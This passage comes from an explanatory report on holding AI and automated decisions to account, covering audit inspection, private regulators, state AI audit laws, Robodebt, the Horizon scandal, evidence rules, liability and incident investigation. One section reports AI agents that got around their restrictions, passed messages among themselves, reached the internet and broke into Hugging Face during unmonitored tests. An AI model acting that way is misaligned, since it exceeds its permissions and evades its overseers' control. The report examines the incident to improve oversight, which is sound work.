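These figures don't measure how often accounts are wrong, because the PCAOB mostly picks audits that look risky and a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were materially wrong (PCAOB 2026). The Gujarat engineers measured the smoke again, whereas PCAOB inspectors mainly check whether the auditor did enough work. An inspector of AI auditors could both read the auditor's files and check a fresh sample of the AI system's outputs.

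Results elsewhere are worse. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives an average deficiency rate across all inspected firms of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits that inspectors selected in 2025. More than 20 years of public inspection have not made well-supported audit opinions routine, though nobody knows how bad the audits would have been without inspection.

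EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The profession's own Center for Audit Quality also treats the falling rates as meaningful progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that the earlier trend would have put the four largest firms at 14% to 17% in 2025, and that such a large one-year fall had a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening at random.

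Kramer suspects political pressure. Under the Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. Firms can challenge draft findings in confidence, and the four firms' latest reports are dated across nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks the board may have removed findings its staff had proposed, though he admits this is speculation.

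The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, so 8% is less unusual than it looks beside the figures since 2022. The rate could also have fallen because inspectors picked different audits, without anyone removing a finding. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone did, because the law keeps the drafts secret. Enforcement has also weakened. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, with penalties down by half to about $17.6 million.

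An inspectorate for AI auditors could face the same suspicion if politicians controlled its budget and appointments. It could reduce that suspicion by publishing how many draft findings it changed after objections, even if it kept the details private.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose that private regulators compete under government control. A government would set a result that AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators that could show their methods achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, monitor the company and penalise violations. The government would check the results and suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients fell short.

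The proposal mainly aims to attract money and talent to building regulatory tools. A private regulator for banks might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments would invent such tools, even if they could hire the engineers. Officials might also find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than a thousand AI companies. The proposal comes partly from inside the industry, since Clark co-founded Anthropic and Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI at the time.

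*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares the idea of competing private regulators with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that can fine or expel American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve FINRA's rules, but it doesn't judge FINRA by set outcomes, and FINRA has no competitors. FINRA is therefore evidence that a private body can regulate under public supervision, but not that competition between such bodies would work.

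The government also needs to be able to tell when a private regulator is failing. It can count car accidents or wrongful loan refusals, but Hadfield's other examples include a requirement that an AI model not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon. If lax regulation allowed one such disaster every 50 years on average, there would still be about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of ten years without one, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the regulator was doing its job. The government would have to judge the regulator's tests instead, which takes much of the expertise it was hoping to get from the regulator.

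A market also needs enough customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a particular type of AI. Their scheme therefore seems better suited to hiring or lending software than to the most advanced general models.

### Would auditors compete on leniency?

Scholl mainly criticises a related proposal from Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Under it, the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. AI developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, an IVO could not fine a developer. Its only serious penalty would be to withdraw certification, and an IVO that did so would lose a customer.

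Scholl expects IVOs to apply the lowest standard the government allows and to compete on speed and price. Customers may not object. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because she could lose the building, but the buyer of an AI product may not bear the harm it does to others, and may take light checking as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features. An IVO with stricter tests would lose business now, while the penalty for lax testing might come years later and be too small to matter.

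Hadfield accepts that private regulators would want to please their clients, but she argues that a regulator caught failing to meet the government's goals would lose its licence and all of its business. Competitors would also have a reason to report cheating. She thinks the threat to revoke a licence is credible as long as several regulators are available to take over the work. Industry would then be no more likely to capture a private regulator than a public one, and perhaps less likely.

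Financial auditing gives reason to doubt that AI verification would keep enough firms for a government to be able to close one. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value, so removing one would disrupt a large part of the economy. AI verification could become just as concentrated if clients prefer well-known firms. Hadfield and Clark suggest limits on market share, which a government would need to impose before any firm became too important to close.

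Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The Gujarat scheme suggests a compromise. Its auditors couldn't compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A public body could pay AI auditors more, or assign them more work, when re-checks confirmed their findings. Auditors would then compete to satisfy that body instead of the developer, but this depends on their findings being possible to re-check.

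### Public inspectors, pooled fees and insurers

Stein and colleagues, whose classification of AI audits appeared earlier, studied nine American industries and found that public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to check. They therefore want governments to evaluate the most safety-critical AI themselves, especially when this requires access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could review management and security and run simpler tests under public supervision. The study compares how regimes are organised but doesn't measure which caught more problems.

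Public inspectors don't have to win clients, but they need adequate funding. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff and suggest paying for them through a mix of taxes and industry fees. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning against underfunding inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and two crashes killed 346 people. Hadfield and Clark describe the agency's oversight as grossly underfunded.

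A common fund is the cheaper option. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Evaluators would then depend less on any one developer for their income. But the fund wouldn't be enough if the developer still chose the evaluator or decided what she could see, which is why Gujarat combined its fund with random assignment.

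More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September that deals with the other kinds of dependence. They want evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and control what they publish. They also want each developer to give several groups the same access its own safety staff have. If a developer then dropped an evaluator that criticized it, the others could notice and continue the evaluations.

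Insurers could choose the auditors instead. An insurer that pays for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to find out how often the system makes them, just as fire insurers had a reason to pay for honest tests of electrical goods. The insurer could charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. But an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it has agreed to pay. If a policy pays at most $50 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $50 million one, so the insurer has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the largest disasters. Insurance would suit frequent, moderate harms, such as faulty diagnoses, as long as the victims can claim compensation.

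### What the new laws require

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. Two California laws followed on 9 September. They set rules for auditors but don't require anyone to hire one, contrary to the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

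| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yearly from 2028, for the largest developers | No | No |
| Who may audit? | A competent auditor with no shared financial interest | From 2029, only auditors on a state register | Organisations that the state designates as IVOs |
| Against what? | The developer's own safety plan | State law that applies to the AI system | State law that applies to the AI system |
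| Who hires and pays? | The developer | The company that wants the audit | The company that wants the audit |
| Who disciplines auditors? | No dedicated body | A state agency, which can remove them from the register | The same agency, which can end the designation |

In Illinois, an auditor has to check whether the developer followed its own plan. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company could do well by setting itself easy targets. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to people who understand advanced AI. But James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times that Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors and no board to discipline bad ones. They founded a company that offers AI assurance, so they would benefit from the profession they want the state to build.

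California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence, according to Mondaq. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. The report must describe its own limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. The state can refer violations to the attorney general. These rules would have stopped some of Andersen's conflicts, but the client still chooses and pays its auditor.

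SB 813 creates the voluntary IVO status and gives companies a reason to get an IVO audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This protection is weaker than the one Fathom proposed, and it probably reduces the damage a lenient IVO could do, since a court can still ask whether the audit was any good. IVOs must report every year on their methods, their governance and any funding that could affect their independence.

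On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open the register that year. Newsom also gave officials until 16 November 2026 to recommend, with help from national experts, whether to place IVOs inside the leading AI companies, have them verify the companies' risk assessments, and require a government-verified "kill switch".

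At the federal level, AI companies have so far made only voluntary commitments. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but has no legal force. A company that hired a weak auditor, or ignored a good one, would risk embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Ted Lieu, one of its supporters, called for a committee vote in September.

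A legal duty can also make audits shallower. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that companies will run tests for show without strong requirements. Both problems are plausible, and re-checking a sample of audits would help with both, because auditors would then run some risk by doing a shallow audit. None of the laws so far clearly provides for such re-checks.

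### Who would do the audits

The Malackowskis argue that nobody is ready to do the audits Illinois will require in 2028. Large accounting firms know how to compare a company's conduct with its written rules, but would have to add expertise in advanced AI. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but mostly test models and don't give formal opinions on compliance. The Malackowskis also think the Illinois law excludes many of these evaluators because they do research with AI developers. The law may exclude fewer than they think, since they describe a ban on shared financial interests, and a research partnership need not involve money.

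Auditors would also need a wide range of skills. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say an evaluation may need to cover subjects including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and they want auditors to examine the incentives inside AI companies too. No small team will be expert in all of these. Accounting firms and evaluators could audit together, but one of them would have to sign the opinion and take responsibility for the other's work.

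Many of the people who understand the most advanced models learned about them at the companies that build them. California's 12-month rule keeps former employees from auditing work they were recently responsible for. But their knowledge can go out of date within a year, and their loyalty to old colleagues or interest in a job offer may last longer. A longer ban would make the shortage of qualified auditors worse.

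METR has relied on donations instead of charging developers for its evaluations, although developers have given it free access to their models. It therefore need not fear losing a fee, but donations may not cover yearly audits of every large developer, and donors have interests of their own. If developers' fees make up the shortfall, evaluators will face the same pressure as the Gujarat auditors did before the experiment.

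## Answering for a decision: appeals, courts, liability and investigations

An audit can find that a lender's refusals were mostly sound, but an applicant who was wrongly refused still needs somebody to reverse the decision and perhaps compensate her for the harm it did in the meantime. Appeals, courts, liability rules and accident investigations have long dealt with human mistakes. They all rely on evidence about what happened, and when a decision was automated, the organisation that made the mistake usually holds nearly all of that evidence.

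### How Robodebt survived its appeals

In 2015 the Australian government began using software to look for overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme later called Robodebt. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces parts of the official inquiry into it. The first version covered 866,857 possible overpayments. The software compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with what recipients had told the welfare department. If the figures differed, the recipient had to explain why online. If she didn't, or the department didn't accept her explanation, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the average as her income for each fortnight.

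But Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. A woman earns A$1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on the benefit for the other half. Averaging gives her an income of A$600 every fortnight, so the software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. She gets a bill for A$3,250, possibly with a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the inquiry, notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

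Staff used to examine the file and could ask employers for information before deciding that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with evidence from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some couldn't respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The department could meanwhile deduct money from their benefits or take their tax refunds. Its own pilot had suggested that 60% of the planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

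People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and other members made similar decisions. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department instead left the rulings unchallenged, rejected their reasoning and went on averaging. So a successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but didn't help others with the same problem.

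Appeals correct few mistakes if few people appeal. Suppose a department issues 100,000 debts and 60,000 of them are wrong. If 5% of the people with wrong debts appeal and all of them win, the tribunal cancels 3,000 debts and the other 57,000 wrong debts stand. The department could truthfully report that the tribunal had overturned only 3% of its decisions, which would sound like a good record.

The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, but the departments concealed critical information from him, including legal advice from 2014. The government did not stop raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court test case that a legal aid organisation had brought for one recipient. It eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Holding individuals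 to account took longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the inquiry had referred to it, appeared more than six years after that court case.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, plain explanations of the process, and publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also called for a public body to audit automated decisions and for the tribunal to publish rulings with wider implications. Publishing Carney's rulings would have made them harder to ignore. A stricter rule would require an agency that loses on a general point either to appeal or to reopen every case with the same fault. Reopening cases is much easier when software made the decisions, because a search can find all the affected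 ones.

### Rights to a person and to an explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the decision.

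In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seemed to leave in the rule. The German credit bureau SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores, while banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In 2025 the court ruled that a customer in Austria who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. Handing over a formula wasn't enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

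Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, even if a person made the final decision. However, it adds nothing where other EU law already gives the same right, and it will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. It also doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. The South African grant agency also gave reasons for its refusals, but applicants couldn't answer them with new evidence.

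In September 2026 California banned employers from firing people by AI alone. The effect of such a ban depends on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated. An Amsterdam appeal court faced this question in 2023, when Uber said its staff had been involved in cutting off several drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. The court found the human involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. Records of how long reviewers spend on each case, and how often they overrule the software, would help other courts judge whether human involvement was more than symbolic.

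American federal law gives people no general right to appeal an AI-based decision to a human. A bill that Senator Ed Markey reintroduced in December 2025 would create such a right, according to GBH's *'Unacceptable': Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025). The Office of Senator Markey's *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026) describes a narrower bill about automated decisions at work. Since reviewers often accept wrong advice, a right to human review is probably more useful if the reviewer hasn't seen the machine's answer, or at least has new evidence to consider.

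### The Post Office and its computer

Someone who can't get a decision reversed may end up in court, where a machine's output can be used as evidence against them. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon to track the money in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches as small businesses, had to cover any shortfall. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions.

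English law once required proof that a computer was working properly before a court could use its records. According to Computer Weekly, a presumption that computers work correctly replaced this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says that in principle a defendant needs only a little evidence to challenge the presumption. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is reliable. But a subpostmaster usually had no evidence except her own word that she hadn't taken the money. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's faults. It took a civil case by more than 500 subpostmasters to establish, in December 2019, that Horizon's bugs could create false shortfalls and had done so. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions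 in bulk.

The presumption is also flawed because a system can be reliable overall even when many of its alarming outputs are wrong. Suppose a system covers 10,000 branches and in a year creates a false shortfall in 20 of them, so it is right about 99.8% of branches. If staff steal money in another 20 branches, half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A prosecutor sees only the 40 branches with shortfalls, so the 99.8% figure hardly bears on whether a particular defendant is guilty.

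The UK government responded in January 2025 with a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly, described in its *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. The presumption was still in force later that year, when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform. Going back to requiring proof in every case could be burdensome, since prosecutors use computer records for almost everything, including phone calls and breath tests. As a compromise, some lawyers and computer scientists have suggested that the party relying on a computer should have to disclose its known faults and how it manages them before a court can presume that the computer worked correctly. That would have helped the subpostmasters if the Post Office had disclosed the faults honestly.

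### Proposed Rule 707

American federal judges screen human experts under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on enough facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The rule may not cover an AI system's conclusion if no expert presents it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works.

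Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to such evidence. The committee that drafts these rules revised the proposal in May 2026. A party would now ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer, and notify the other side in advance. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

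The committee's explanatory note lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the opposing party can get access;
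- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why the system works.

A judge should normally exclude a system's result from evidence if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but an expert could still make it admissible with validation studies. A developer with a properly drawn sample of real outputs would therefore have a legal advantage over one with only benchmark scores.

Critics disagree about whether the rule is too strict or unnecessary. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls it redundant because existing rules already deal with complex computer analysis. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others feared that the rule would encourage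 this. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". If Roth is right, the rule would close a gap while placing little burden on parties who already bring an expert.

Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting. A year later, the committee decided not to send the revised draft out for comment yet and to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. The first draft covered anything "machine-generated", but the revised draft covers only "artificial intelligence", meaning systems that make predictions,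 recommendations or decisions, so it would probably exclude an accounting program like Horizon.

### Paying for signed work

A professional who signs a piece of work accepts responsibility for it, however she produced it. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report on the software that penalises jobseekers. The report contained invented references and a made-up quotation from the judgment in the test case that ended Robodebt's income averaging. An academic noticed the mistakes, and Deloitte's corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. The refund compensated the government for poor work, but a jobseeker harmed by bad advice in such a report would have had no contract with Deloitte to rely on.

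Courts can punish lawyers who cite cases invented by AI. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. A public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin now lists more than 1,000 cases worldwide in which courts dealt with AI-invented material, many of them involving people without a lawyer. Fines haven't stopped the practice, but the database can't show how common it is, because it includes only what an opponent or judge noticed and doesn't count filings without such mistakes. Invented cases are also much quicker to spot than real cases that don't support the argument they're cited for.

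A signature is therefore better evidence of who will pay than of whether anyone checked the work properly. Liability can still make checking more likely. In the earlier example, errors cost an average of $100 per output, and the firm skipped a $60 check unless it bore at least 60% of that loss. The share that a firm bears through lawsuits is roughly:

share borne = chance that the victim finds out × chance that she then claims and wins × share of her loss that she recovers

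If half of the victims find out, a fifth of those claim and win, and the winners recover their full losses, the firm bears 10% of the total loss. It expects to pay $10 per output, so it skips the $60 check. A court could restore the incentive to check by multiplying damages by six. A law could do so by requiring the firm to tell everyone affected by a known error and making claims easier to prove, so that all victims find out and 60% win. Damages set too high could make firms abandon useful systems or cause the kind of paralysis that Orban predicts.

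The organisation using an AI system usually has to answer to the victim first. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The organisation can then try to recover the money from the supplier, but supply contracts often cap what the supplier owes.

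New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, let victims claim compensation from software makers without proving negligence. If a case is too technical for a victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the harm. But the rules cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who is wrongly refused a loan because of software can't claim under them. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

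### What insurers cover

Insurance can weaken the incentive to check, because the insurer pays for the mistakes. If the firm in the example processes 1,000 outputs, its errors do $100,000 of damage. If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the firm checks, the firm has no reason to spend $60,000 on checking. If the insurer cuts the premium by $90,000 for firms that can prove they check, the firm saves $30,000 by checking. To offer such a discount, the insurer needs reliable error rates, and few exist for AI.

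Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professionals and company directors. Insurers particularly fear that a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of clients at once, because insurers normally depend on claims being mostly unrelated.

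Some companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies can pay when a model performs worse than an agreed level, and the insurer assesses the model before setting the terms. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. An insurer that writes the standard could make it too easy to meet in order to sell policies, but whoever carries the risk would lose money if certified systems often failed.

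### Finding causes without assigning blame

Lawsuits are a poor way to learn from an accident, because anyone who might have to pay has a reason to say little. Aviation therefore separates the search for causes from blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony. The airline and manufacturer contribute technical staff, but not lawyers or insurers. Victims can still sue and use the facts investigators collect, but the board's conclusion about probable cause can't be evidence in a damages case. Pilots can also report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, and usually escape a penalty if they broke a rule by accident.

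The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal security test, shows how far AI is from this arrangement. OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The research groups wrote a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026). OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, whose advisers included the security firm CrowdStrike.

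| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI | American air accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up? | The two groups, by agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI | A public board, under federal law |
| Who chose the questions? | The groups and OpenAI, which agreed on seven | OpenAI | The board |
| What could investigators see? | About 1,300 records of agents' work, messages between agents, and nine researchers in interviews | Its own systems and staff | Wreckage, recorders, company records, witnesses |
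| Who could compel evidence? | Nobody | Nobody outside the company | The board |
| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI could remove non-public information | OpenAI | The board |

The outside investigators depended on OpenAI to select the evidence. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the limits of this collection, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records from a broader search. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. This was a good check and OpenAI cooperated, but the investigators could have done nothing if the company had refused.

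Outsiders also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had locked away even from its own researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists being able to run the model among the things METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, along with complete records, staff interviews and searches of the training data. Locking up a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

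The most important limit was that the agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how well the company had investigated. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on who missed the warnings. The company says that one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but that no such monitoring was running on these tests. These admissions are more believable because they are embarrassing. But Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their agreement. An air accident board would have questioned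 the staff involved about the warnings.

The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. They also disclose that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected their judgement in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. A board that could investigate without an invitation wouldn't have this concern.

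Two bills in Congress would create such a board. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes a proposal by Markey for a five-member body that could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings, and would collect anonymous reports of near misses. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November, would put a board inside the government's cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* explains that this board would have no power to regulate and would not assign civil or criminal liability. A board within an agency is easier for politicians to close. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members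 of an earlier federal board for cyber incidents while it was still investigating a major attack.

Both bills concentrate on cyber incidents. It isn't clear that either board would investigate software that wrongly refused a million benefit claims, which would harm more people than many break-ins but wouldn't trigger a security alert. Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt had powers to compel evidence, but it began almost three years after income averaging ended, and it looked for individuals to blame as well as for causes. Looking for blame was reasonable given that officials had hidden legal advice, but it wouldn't encourage staff to report their own mistakes early.

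### Blame for what nobody foresaw

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some harm done by learning machines is nobody's fault. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and that the makers of a machine that changes through learning may be able to do neither. It would therefore be unfair to blame them, or an operator who could not have foreseen the harm.

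The argument doesn't help the people behind Robodebt, since the department's pilot and the tribunal had both exposed the fault. It applies better to the Hugging Face break-in, because probably nobody at OpenAI predicted the exact steps the agents took. But negligence usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not its details. OpenAI had evidence from May that its agents were getting around their restrictions, but it ran the July tests without monitoring that it used elsewhere. Somebody decided to run the tests that way, and it is fair to ask whether that decision was careless, even if its consequences were a surprise.

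Another reply is that compensation doesn't require blame. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for injuries even if she was careful, because she chose to keep it. On the same principle, a company that profits from an unpredictable system could have to pay for the system's mistakes. The new EU product rules partly allow for Matthias's objection, since a manufacturer can normally avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The victim then bears the loss, although she had even less chance of foreseeing it.

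Naming a responsible person in advance can be unfair in a different way. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A caseworker who has to approve 200 automated refusals a day would be in that position. Holding her manager responsible is fairer, because the manager can slow the work down, order a check or switch the system off. A manager who had run the system for a year without measuring its errors could hardly call them unforeseeable, since rechecking a few hundred refusals would have revealed them.
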